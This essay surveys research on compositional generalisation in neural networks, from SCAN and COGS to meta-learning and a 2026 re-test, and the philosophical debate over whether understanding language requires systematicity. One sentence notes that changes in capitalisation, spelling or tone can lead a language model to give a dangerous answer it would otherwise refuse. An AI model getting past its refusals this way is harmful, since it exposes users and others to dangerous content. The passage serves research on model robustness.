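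This method works only where a program can find a suitable grammar. The kind Qiu and colleagues used pairs each phrase with a piece of the output, and Drozdov and colleagues point out that the variables in CFQ's queries do not fit this scheme. The grammar also deserves part of the credit for the network's success, because the recombined examples make new combinations familiar to the network.

### Building structure into the network

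Other researchers changed the network to treat similar words alike from the start. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network with two streams. One uses word order to determine which word each action should come from. The other stores what each word means, without information about the words around it. If the network learns from "walk twice" to produce the first word's action two times, it can then do the same with "jump", because the stream that handles order need not distinguish between the verbs. The design did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

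Jonathan Gordon and colleagues (2020) built a network in which swapping "jump" and "walk" in a command is mathematically guaranteed to swap JUMP and WALK in the output, whatever the weights are. Kim and Linzen note that it solved all the SCAN tests with withheld verbs. However, the designer has to decide beforehand which words are interchangeable, which is easy for four verbs in an invented language and much harder for English.

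Several teams reached 100% on SCAN, including the length split, with systems that infer explicit symbolic rules. Among systems of this kind, LeAR, by Chenyao Liu and colleagues (2021), was the most successful on richer data. It builds a tree for each sentence and assigns an operation on meanings to each step in the tree, so it comes close to implementing Montague's definition of a compositional language. LeAR scored 90.9% on the CFQ splits and 97.7% on COGS. Drozdov and colleagues object that such specialised designs tend to suit one task at a time, and success on SCAN has often not carried over to harder datasets.

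### Pretraining

T5 has no built-in grammar, yet pretraining alone gave it a large advantage on COGS. It scored 89.8%, compared with 35% for the best network that Kim and Linzen trained from scratch. A large body of English pretraining text contains most of the words in COGS in many grammatical positions, so "hedgehog" as an object is new relative to the COGS training set but not relative to all the text the model was trained on.

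On CFQ, pretraining helped less. The smallest of three versions of T5 averaged 34.6% on the MCD splits, the middle one 40.9% and the largest, with three billion weights, 49.5%. Jonathan Herzig and colleagues (2021) then trained T5 to produce an intermediate form of the query, closer in structure to the English question, which a program converted into SPARQL. The largest model's score rose to 83.9%. Since the questions were the same, much of the earlier difficulty must have come from the form of the answer, which makes it harder to treat a CFQ score as a measure of how well a model understands questions.

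### Prompting a model to break a sentence into parts

Prompting leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples and a new problem into the model's input, and the model continues the text. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also include intermediate steps. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 adapted to computer code, on SCAN's length split. Codex scored 16.7% with plain examples, 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with the paper's own method, least-to-most prompting.

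The method uses two prompts. The first has eight examples of how to break a command into shorter ones. Given "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The second prompt has 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. The model translates "look right", and the program adds the answer to the prompt before the model translates "look around right". This continues up to the full command, so the model has to take only one new step at each stage.

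To keep the prompts short, the model writes "turn right, then look, four times" as a multiplication, which a script expands at the end. The model got only 13 commands in the test set wrong. In six cases it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", such as by repeating a turn and a run 9 times instead of 4 × 3 = 12. In the other seven it translated both halves correctly but joined them as if "after" meant "and". Two other OpenAI models scored 76.0% and 60.7% with the same prompts, so the method's accuracy depends on the model as well as the decomposition.

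Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of everything in SCAN, and they wrote the decomposition examples themselves. The 99.7% therefore shows that a model can reliably apply rules to commands longer than those in its prompt when a person has already worked out how to divide the problem. It does not show that the model could learn the rules from the thousands of shorter commands, as Lake and Baroni's networks had to.

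Drozdov and colleagues, some of whom were also on Zhou's team, adapted the method to CFQ and COGS, where they faced three obstacles. English questions are harder to divide than SCAN commands, the vocabulary is too large for one prompt to cover, and some phrases have no fixed translation. For example, "a art director" becomes a clause meaning that someone art-directed M0 in one CFQ question, and a clause meaning that someone is an art director by profession in another.

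A series of prompts first leads the model to parse the sentence into a tree of clauses and phrases. A program then searches a small pool of training examples for ones whose trees resemble parts of this tree, and puts between 4 and 35 of them into the prompt for a CFQ question. Finally, the model works up from short but complete questions, such as "What was produced by an art director", to the full one. Each step is a whole question, so every phrase keeps the context it needs.

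The method averaged 95.0% on CFQ's MCD splits with a pool of 1,000 examples, about 1% of the CFQ training data. On COGS it scored 99.2%, using 89 examples that the researchers picked to cover the different kinds of verb, plus 28 that appeared in every prompt.

| System | CFQ, MCD splits (%) | COGS generalisation set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 17.9 | 35 |
| T5, smallest version | 34.6 | 89.8 |
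| T5, smallest version, with generated examples | – | 99.5 |
| T5, largest version | 49.5 | – |
| T5, largest version, with intermediate form | 83.9 | – |
| LeAR | 90.9 | 97.7 |
| Codex with decomposition | 95.0 | 99.2 |

Most of the gain on the first MCD split came from using a large pretrained model and giving it relevant examples, and decomposition added less. The networks that Keysers and colleagues trained from scratch scored between 29% and 37% on that split. On 500 questions from it, Codex scored 80.8% with plain examples, 87.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 94.4% with decomposition.

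Drozdov and colleagues also made the task somewhat easier. They replaced 52 of Freebase's codes with readable names and, on COGS, used logical forms without numbered variables. Simplifying the CFQ data changed T5's scores by only one or two points, so it cannot explain much, at least for T5. Codex might also have seen the test data, which had been public for two years or more. They think this unlikely because plain prompting did worse than decomposition, and because decomposition requires the model to answer intermediate questions that appear in no dataset. This is a fair argument against memorised answers, but it doesn't show how much the model had already learned about questions and queries of this type.

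### Training a network to compose

All of these remedies add something outside ordinary training, such as a grammar, a special design or a person's analysis of the task. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, asked whether a standard Transformer could learn to compose if it was trained specifically to do so. They also tested people on the same task, whereas earlier work on the systematicity of networks had mostly relied on thought experiments about people.

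The task uses invented words and coloured circles. Four words name colours, so "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three more act on their neighbours:

| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the preceding colour three times | "dax fep" → red red red |
| blicket | Puts the second colour between two copies of the first | "wif blicket dax" → green red green |
| kiki | Puts the result of what follows before the result of what precedes | "dax kiki lug" → blue red |

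The words also combine. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green, because "kiki" applies last and moves blue to the front. Participants saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then gave the outputs for 10 new instructions. The fourth colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN.

Lake and Baroni analysed the answers of 25 people, after excluding five who failed attention checks. The participants gave the correct output 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when it was longer than any output in the examples. Random guessing would be correct 2.8% of the time for an output of two circles and much less often for longer ones. In 24.4% of the errors, participants translated each word as one circle, as if "fep" were just another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on instructions with "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words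 instead of reversing them.

A second experiment tested for the same tendencies by having 29 people guess what seven unfamiliar instructions might mean, without any examples. Most used one circle per word and kept the order of the words, and 27 of the 29 gave each instruction a different answer.

The training method, called meta-learning for compositionality, changes what words mean from one task to the next. Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 small tasks, or episodes, each with its own random grammar. "Dax" might mean red in one episode and repeat its neighbour in the next, whereas in ordinary training its meaning would stay fixed. In each episode, the network received the study examples and a new instruction as one string, and had to produce the output for that instruction. Memorising word meanings across episodes did not help, so the network could reduce its error only by working out the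 meanings from the study examples and combining them. It also had to reproduce the outputs of the study examples, which Lake and Baroni found important for successful training.

In the version meant to resemble people, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a human-like error in about 20% of training cases. Half of these errors followed the one-circle-per-word pattern, and the other half applied the rules but sometimes swapped their arguments. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network the grammar from the human experiment, which they had kept out of the training episodes. The network has about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

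| | People (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the output is longer than any in the examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| One circle per word, as a share of all errors | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Colours in word order, as a share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3 | 13.8 |

These scores come from the best of ten training runs, with the network's answers sampled in proportion to their probability. When Lake and Baroni always took its most probable answer instead, it got all 10 instructions right. An ordinary Transformer that they trained on only the 14 study examples got none right in any of its ten runs.

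The close match in overall accuracy is weak evidence that the network generalises as people do, because Lake and Baroni set the rate of errors in training to match the human rate. The network's pattern of errors also only roughly matches the human one. Stronger evidence is that the network predicted which instructions people would find harder, with a correlation of 0.79 across the 10 items. Lake and Baroni also measured the probability each model assigned to people's answers. On this measure, a hand-written program with the correct grammar and the same built-in biases did as well as the network on the main task. In the experiment without examples, the network did much better than the program when it was trained on some participants' guesses and tested on the others'.

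Lake and Baroni then applied the method to SCAN and COGS. In each episode, they shuffled the meanings of certain words, so that "jump" might mean WALK, and gave the network a few examples from which to work out the current meanings. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on withheld "jump" commands, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the 18 lexical cases in COGS.

The 6.08% is the score of an ordinary Transformer, and it is surprisingly low compared with the scores Kim and Linzen reported. One likely reason is that they stopped training once the score on familiar data stopped improving, while Lake and Baroni trained for 300 passes through the data regardless. At least some of the early failure on COGS therefore seems to have come from the training schedule rather than an inability to combine familiar parts.

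Shuffling words did not help the meta-trained network with new structures. It got every item wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the test items are new, but does not by itself enable a network to generalise beyond that range.

### The 2026 re-test

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the network within that range. They used Lake and Baroni's most accurate version, which had been trained only on correct answers. They kept the grammar and study examples from the original test, replaced its instructions with 100 random ones, and ran each instruction under every possible pairing of words with colours. The network solved 51 instructions under every pairing, 24 under only some pairings,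 and 25 under none.

One of the failures, written with the words in the table above, is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs by a single word from an instruction that the network could handle. If "dax" is red and "zup" is yellow, the answer should be yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. Across 4,320 pairings, the network gave the correct answer 1,993 times, or 46%. Goodale and Mascarenhas also considered another way of grouping the words, which the study examples do not strictly rule out. Counting both answers as correct raises the figure to 70%.

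Accuracy also depended on which colour the isolated word named (62.1% for green, 16.1% for yellow), although nothing in the task makes one colour harder than another. Brenden Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, accuracy on this instruction rose from 46% to 64%, but it still ranged from 41.4% for yellow to 75.8% for red. The improvement is also a sign of fragility, because the order of the examples does not affect what the words mean.

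They next changed the rule for "fep" from three repetitions to other numbers. Every rule in the training episodes had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less accurately as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to "repeat" it once, which only requires leaving it unchanged. It failed on these rules even when the query was identical to a study example and it only had to copy the answer. A new network trained without any rules that produced four circles could not reliably handle four repetitions, although its training had included rules that produced three and five.

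Lake and Baroni's account of the method predicts the failure at nine repetitions. The 25 failed instructions are harder to reconcile with that account, because they use the same words, rules and study examples as the test on which the network scored 100%. That test had only 10 instructions, and the score seems a poor guide to how well the network handles the whole grammar.

It is less clear how people would compare, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give them the new instructions. They expect people would easily fill in a missing case such as four repetitions, which seems likely. But people made errors on about one in five of the original instructions, and nobody knows how they would do on the 100 random ones. The re-test shows that the network is not systematic by the standard of the rules, but it does not show how far the network falls short of people. Goodale and Mascarenhas also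 argue that correct behaviour would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of systematicity.

### Models that reason in several steps

Large language models face a different compositional problem when an answer depends on a long chain of intermediate results. *Faith and Fate*, by Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), studied this with multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem that requires choosing numbers from a list under constraints. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on a very large number of smaller multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the same size but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of the calculation to pieces seen in training rather than carrying out a general procedure. The models they tested answered without the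 long written reasoning that developers have since trained models to produce.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included one of the newer reasoning models in its tests. The tests are visual puzzles on 10-by-10 grids, in which an object's shape, colour and neighbour each determine a change. For example, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and objects next to a grey diagonal might grow upwards. A model sees examples of single changes and pairs of changes, then has to apply all three at once to an object that is L-shaped, green and next to the diagonal.

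A Transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained by Lake and Baroni's method on nearly 83,000 episodes, far outperformed GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step. It did about as well as a model with eight billion weights that had won a 2024 competition on similar puzzles and that trains further on the examples in each test problem.

The small network had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained on this exact type of puzzle, while the three general models had only a written or pictorial prompt. Mondorf and colleagues also ran o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. All three general models date from 2024 or early 2025 and have been replaced by stronger ones, so their scores don't establish a limit on what language models can do. The result extends the 2023 study by showing that the training method also works outside language,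 on combinations of changes that the network had not met in training.

### Where the gap between models and people remains

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that networks now compose about as well as people when researchers hold both to the same standard. This is a much more favourable view of neural networks than Lake took in his first SCAN study. Language models can prove in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared often in their training data. Even in text generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in the model's training data.

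They still see a gap, mainly in how models respond to details that should not matter. A change in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to give a dangerous answer it would otherwise refuse. Models also do worse when their training data make the correct answer improbable. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or lose track when a description lists many objects.

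People share some of these weaknesses. They judge an argument more valid when they believe its conclusion, and they have trouble following deeply nested sentences. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks have trouble with long sequences, but point out that linguists excuse the human difficulty as a limit on memory, and that the same excuse may apply to some of the networks' failures. They regard the amount of training data as a clearer difference, since a language model is trained on trillions of words and a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million.

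Goodale and Mascarenhas reach the opposite conclusion a year later, that networks of standard design do not behave systematically. Their own experiments support this for one small network with a fixed vocabulary. For large language models, they cite only a test from the supplement to the 2023 study, in which GPT-4 got 58% of the invented-word items right. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes about what language models can do. To settle the matter, they call for tasks that differ from anything in the models' training data and that put people and machines on an equal footing. Giving the 100 random instructions from the re-test to both people and current language models would be a good start.

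## Does understanding a language require systematic compositionality?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper is the usual source for the idea that a network does not understand language if it cannot recombine familiar words. The paper is about the structure of the human mind, however, so using its conclusion to judge whether a network understands language requires a further argument.

### The argument from systematicity

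Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the fact that nobody grows up speaking English and knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. They contrast this with learning a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone who learned that way might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Speakers do learn vocabulary piecemeal, since plenty of people know "cat" and not "deciduous conifer", but they don't learn sentences this way.

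Sentence structure would explain the difference. Suppose a speaker has learned that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase can form an English sentence, and that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases. If they accept "John loves the girl", they must also accept "the girl loves John" and "John loves John". If sentences had no structure, understanding one of these would help with the others no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree".

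Fodor and Pylyshyn then apply the same reasoning to thought. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so people who understand both sentences can think both thoughts, and there seem to be no people who can think only one. They expect the same of animals, since it would be strange to find one that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They explain this by proposing that the mental representations of the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. The mind would then work with something like sentences, in a "language of thought".

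An older argument for the same conclusion relied on productivity, the ability to understand sentences of any length. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected that premise, pointing out that people get lost in sentences as short as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it relies only on sentences that everyone can understand.

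Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks offer no such explanation. A simple network with one unit for each concept might represent "John loves the girl" by switching on the units for John, loving and the girl, but it would then represent "the girl loves John" in exactly the same way. A designer can separate the two by using different units for John as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. But those two units are then no more related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle", so the network doesn't explain why a mind that has one should also have the other. They concluded that the mind is not a network in any sense that matters to psychology, and that a network could at most describe how the brain carries out the operations of a symbolic mind.

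### Explaining systematicity and displaying it

Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that this is a demand for an explanation, and that a network's systematic behaviour alone does not provide one. They imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. For example, a could mean Ann, b Bill and R "sees". The simplest way to store this language is probably a list of the four sentences with their meanings, and a mind with that list would make no mistakes.

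But suppose that every mind in the group has all four sentences. The list doesn't explain this, because a list of only three would be just as good. A description with two names, one relation and a rule that either name can go in either position explains it, because it generates exactly these four sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an account of this kind to explain why no human mind has "John loves the girl" but lacks "the girl loves John".

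Behaviour can still be evidence about what produces it. The philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a slightly larger language, with ten names and ten predicates that make 100 sentences. As Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a review of compositionality from philosophy to deep learning, Evans proposed a way to tell a speaker who knows 20 words and a rule from one who knows 100 separate sentences. Both are taught a new sentence, Fz, which contains a new name, z. Only the speaker with the rule can then understand z with the other nine predicates. SCAN's held-out "jump" test works in much the same way.

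Symbolic systems need not be systematic either. A programmer could write a symbolic grammar in which a may only come first, so that aRb is a sentence and bRa is not. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a grammar needs an extra category of names, which nobody would add without a reason, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. This seems right, but the symbolic explanation then depends on the systematic grammar being simpler. Simple networks have other defaults, and the question is whether training or design can give them a similar default.

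### Smolensky's reply and the charge of mere implementation

Paul Smolensky, another leading connectionist, agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes ingenuity to achieve in a network. He took up the challenge by designing networks that represent a sentence by combining a vector for each word with a vector for its role. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the core claim behind such models is that a network can have a syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without being a traditional symbolic system. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of the traditional theory's tree structures and insisted that the problem remained unsolved.

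This exchange illustrates the dilemma that Russin and colleagues draw from the 1988 paper. A network that does not behave systematically is a poor model of the human mind, but one that does may simply be running a symbolic system. In that case, the network could help explain how a brain runs such a system, but psychologists would learn nothing new about thinking from it.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Everyone in the debate agrees that a network can implement a symbolic computer, and that such a network would be systematic. But Fodor and Pylyshyn argue from features that all networks share, and never explain why a network that implements a symbolic computer would be an exception. Taken at face value, their argument therefore rules out systematic networks that they accept are possible.

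Chalmers traces the error to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In many networks the pattern for "John" changes with its position in the sentence, so "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" get different but related patterns. Some philosophers who accept that the argument fails still accept its conclusion. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that the language of thought survives connectionists' counterexamples, and offers a different argument for it.

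In one of those counterexamples, Chalmers trained a network to compress each of 250 short sentences, half active and half passive, into a pattern over 13 units. He then trained a second network on 75 of the active sentences to turn the pattern for a sentence like "John loves Michael" into the pattern for "Michael is loved by John". It did this correctly for all 50 remaining active sentences, without unpacking any pattern into words. Chalmers took this to show that a network can respond to structure without implementing a symbolic procedure, which always extracts the parts first.

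The result does show that, but only for an easy kind of novelty, the weakest of Hadley's three levels. Each position had five possible words, and the 75 training sentences were a random sample, so every word almost certainly occurred in every position during training. The first network had also trained on all 250 sentences, including those that were new to the second.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already raised a different objection in 1990. They granted that someone could wire a network to be systematic, but said that someone could equally well wire one that is not, and they asked for an explanation of why systematicity is a law for minds. Hadley doubted that any existing network could provide one if their analysis was correct. Chalmers replied that a differently wired human brain might not be systematic either. The law is that minds which develop under normal conditions turn out systematic,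 and Chalmers admitted that connectionists had no account of development that would explain this.

Current language models at least have a known training history, which might one day supply such an account. Griffiths and colleagues point out that these models learn from text and computer code, which are products of symbolic systems such as grammars and programming languages. On their view, symbols describe the problem that both people and networks have to solve, while networks may describe how both approximately solve it. This explains why training would push a network towards systematic behaviour, but it doesn't show that every network trained this way must become systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas similarly object that Lake and Baroni don't explain why their meta-learning should guarantee systematicity.

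Whether a successful network is *merely* implementing symbols is also an open question in each case. Russin and colleagues observe that a network might have learned a symbolic procedure but that nothing guarantees it, and they recommend looking inside the networks to find out. A theorist could guarantee it by counting anything that behaves systematically as a symbolic system, but calling a network symbolic would then only restate that it behaves systematically, without explaining why.

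The objection that a network merely implements a symbolic system hardly matters to whether it understands language. Such a network has exactly the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must have. This might disappoint a psychologist looking for a new theory, but it would be an odd reason to deny that the network understands.

### From human minds to a precondition for understanding

Even if human minds are systematic, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, it does not follow that understanding requires systematicity. Every person who understands English also has a heart, but nobody concludes that understanding English requires one. Anyone who claims that understanding requires systematicity has to show that systematicity is part of what understanding is.

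The best reason to think that understanding a language requires systematic compositionality comes from what it takes to know a word. Knowing what "loves" means includes knowing which of the two people does the loving. If someone responds correctly to "John loves the girl" but can't make sense of "the girl loves John", it seems that they never knew what "loves" meant and got the first sentence right in some other way, perhaps by memorising it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's underlying principle is that, to the extent that a language is systematic, a word must make approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression it occurs in. This principle also explains why some inferences are easy. "Is a brown cow" implies "is brown" and "is a cow", "is a red square" implies "is red" and "is a square", and a speaker who knows the pattern can apply it to adjectives and nouns they have never seen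 combined.

Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, used inferences to test whether networks give words a constant meaning. Each network had to choose which of seven logical relations held between two sentences, such as the first entailing the second or the two being negations of each other. The sentences came from an artificial language and followed a fixed pattern, as in "All brown dogs that bark don't run", where the adjective, the phrase after the noun and the negation are optional.

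The nouns and verbs came in blocks of six nouns and six verbs, arranged from narrow to broad, as in dogs, mammals, animals. Words from different blocks never occurred together. The words "all", "some" and "don't" had the same meaning in every block, so the networks had plenty of evidence that their meaning does not depend on the topic. Goodwin and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 20 blocks (about 52,000 sentence pairs) and again on 185 blocks (about 479,000). On new sentence pairs made of familiar words, all four scored between 93% and 96%.

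They then replaced the nouns and verbs with words that had never occurred in training. A reader does not need to know what a blicket is, or what it is to wug, to see that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" cannot both be true. When the two sentences share their noun and verb, as here, the answer depends only on familiar words. The networks did worst when the sentences were negations of each other:

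| Network | New pairs, familiar words, 20 blocks (%) | Negation pairs, invented words, 20 blocks (%) | Negation pairs, invented words, 185 blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 95.1 | 55.7 | 84.2 |
| Convolutional | 95.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Recurrent with attention | 93.1 | 23.7 | 80.0 |
| InferSent, another recurrent design | 96.0 | 90.7 | 85.5 |

The scores also depended on which invented words the sentences contained, even though all of these words were meaningless to the network. For negation pairs, the standard deviation across invented vocabularies was 11–20 percentage points, compared with about one point or less for familiar words. Another test reversed the order of the sentences in pairs with invented words that a network had classified correctly. If one sentence is the negation of another, the second is also the negation of the first, yet after training on 20 blocks the networks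 classified only 57–67% of the reversed negation pairs correctly.

These results support the defender on one point, that networks can score 95% on new sentences with an unstable grasp of "all" and "some". What the networks had learned about those words partly depended on the nouns and verbs around them. Invented words could also cause errors simply because they are unfamiliar inputs. Goodwin and colleagues checked for this and found that the vectors for invented words had much the same lengths and distribution as those for trained words.

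The experiment is weaker evidence that the networks understood nothing. With the larger training set, 22 of the 24 scores on the other six relations were above 87%. The networks also learned the language without pretraining, and none was a Transformer, so the scores do not apply to current language models.

### Is systematicity necessary?

Idioms are the obvious difficulty for the view that understanding a language requires systematic compositionality. Knowing "the", "man", "kicked" and "bucket" is not enough to work out that "the man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, and knowing the idiom does not help with "the man kicked over the bucket". Competent speakers therefore have to memorise some phrases whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede this, but argue that idioms support their case, because systematicity breaks down exactly where words stop making their usual contribution to meaning.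 This is what we should expect if that constant contribution is what produces systematicity.

Words whose meanings change with context are harder to set aside because they are so common. A good book is good to read, a good rest leaves one refreshed, and a good fight may be fun to watch. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who identified the meaning of a word with its use, thought it pointless to look for a single contribution that a word makes to every sentence, so he rejected compositionality. Russin and colleagues remark that Fodor later reversed the argument, taking compositionality as given and concluding that the theory of meaning as use must be false.

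Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that people overestimate how much word meanings vary. They proposed that "good" has one meaning, roughly "answers to the relevant interest in ___". This would explain how we can partly interpret "a good flurg" without knowing what a flurg is. It must be one that gives people whatever they want from flurgs. They treated "chicken" as ambiguous between the animal and the food. If the words "feed the" could create the animal meaning, "feed the veal" would sound fine too.

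The proposal for "good" is plausible, but it means that much of a phrase's meaning comes from something other than composition. To fill in the blank for "a good fight", a listener has to know what people want from fights, which neither the grammar nor the meaning of "good" supplies. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves said it is uncertain how compositional and how systematic natural languages are. Understanding English can hardly require more systematicity than English has.

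Goodwin and colleagues make this more precise with a scale of how much a word's meaning varies between uses. Logical notation and programming languages are near one end, where a symbol means almost the same thing everywhere. At the other end, a word has a new and unrelated meaning every time it occurs, so nobody could learn anything from past uses. Natural languages are somewhere in between, and words within a language also differ, with "all" and "some" varying much less than "good". A learner that gave "good" a rigid meaning would misunderstand English, as would one that let the meaning of "all" drift. Understanding a language therefore requires varying each word's meaning about as much as other speakers do.

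A separate objection is that people make mistakes too. In Lake and Baroni's experiment with invented words, people got about one instruction in five wrong. If those errors don't show that people lack understanding, perhaps similar errors don't show that networks lack it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered a similar objection about long sentences. People can often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, which suggests that they know the rules but run short of memory or attention. Everyone can also follow the long chain of clauses in the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built", so complex structure alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

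The distinction between what someone knows and how well they perform on a given occasion is reasonable. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a person might stumble over a sentence about Bill only because of a bad experience with someone called Bill. But a defender who uses the distinction to excuse people's errors has to apply it to networks too, and ask whether a network's errors look like the result of limited resources. The errors of the small network that Goodale and Mascarenhas re-tested do not look like this. It could learn a rule that repeats a colour several times but not one that leaves the colour as it is, even though the second rule takes less memory.

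There is less direct evidence about people than the confident tone of the 1988 paper suggests. *Systematicity*, which compared people with networks, supports Fodor and Pylyshyn because people generalised from structure alone, while two widely used types of network did not do so to the same degree. But Griffiths and colleagues report that people rely on heuristics that depart from strict rules, and that networks trained on human answers can capture this variety better than purely symbolic models. Both findings can be true, since people may be able to follow a rule and still often take shortcuts.

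Finally, understanding may come in degrees. A tourist who has memorised fifty phrases and can change the noun in ten of them understands more than one who can't, and less than a native speaker. Systematicity comes in degrees too, as Hadley's levels show, so a defender of the requirement could say that the more systematic someone's grasp of a language is, the more of it they understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn would resist a very gradual picture, citing evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never have a stage when the noun phrases they can use as subjects differ in structure from those they can use as objects. Children seem to have this part of grammar from the start, even if other parts come later. The gradual view fits second-language learners and idioms better, but it replaces a strict requirement for understanding with a claim about how much of a language someone understands.

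### Is it sufficient?

It is easy to write a program that composes perfectly without anything most people would call understanding. The program that generated CFQ would score 100% on every split, because its output defines the right answer. Nobody thinks that a few lines of code applying SCAN's rules understand what jumping is, but they would also score 100% on every split of SCAN.

Older programs did something similar with ordinary English. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes SHRDLU, which turned English sentences into commands in a simulated world of blocks, and LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks for NASA by applying grammatical rules recursively. Such programs were laborious to write, handled ambiguity badly, and often broke when people phrased things in unexpected ways. They struggled mostly with the parts of English that rules of combination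 don't cover.

A defender of the precondition can accept all of this, since the ability to recombine words might be required for understanding without being enough for it, just as knowing the rules of chess is required for playing it well. Chalmers made a related point about minds in general, that perception, memory, association and categorisation have little to do with composition, and that even language involves more than composition. Proving that a model understands language would take much more than a high SCAN score.

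According to one influential view, the rule-based programs lack any connection between words and the world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish the form of language (its marks or sounds) from its meaning, which they define as the relation between forms and what people intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

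Their best-known illustration has two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that an angry bear is coming and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

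If this is right, even a perfect score on tests like SCAN and COGS would not show understanding. The task in both is to turn one string into another. The logical form for "A cat smiled" is also just a string, and the word "cat" in it is no more connected to actual cats than the word in the sentence.

One reply appeals to the theory of meaning as use. The linguist J. R. Firth held that we can know a word "by the company it keeps", and Millière reviews how much of a word's meaning networks can recover from the words that appear around it. In one well-known system, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen". If a word's meaning consists largely of its relations to other words, a network trained on text has access to much of it. Bender and Koller could answer that knowing all the relations between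 words still isn't enough to tell which word refers to bears.

Another reply is that the argument applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Many current models also train on images or on the results of running the programs they write, which connects some of their words to things other than words. Neither reply shows that composition is sufficient for understanding. They suggest only that meaning might come from something other than rules, and someone who thinks understanding requires compositionality can accept that.

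### Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

By late 2026, AI models had answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, after working for 88 hours. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published in October, describes how one of the company's models found, without human input, the core of a method that refutes a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In the same year, Goodale and Mascarenhas showed that a small Transformer could handle one instruction in an invented language and fail on another that differed by a single word.

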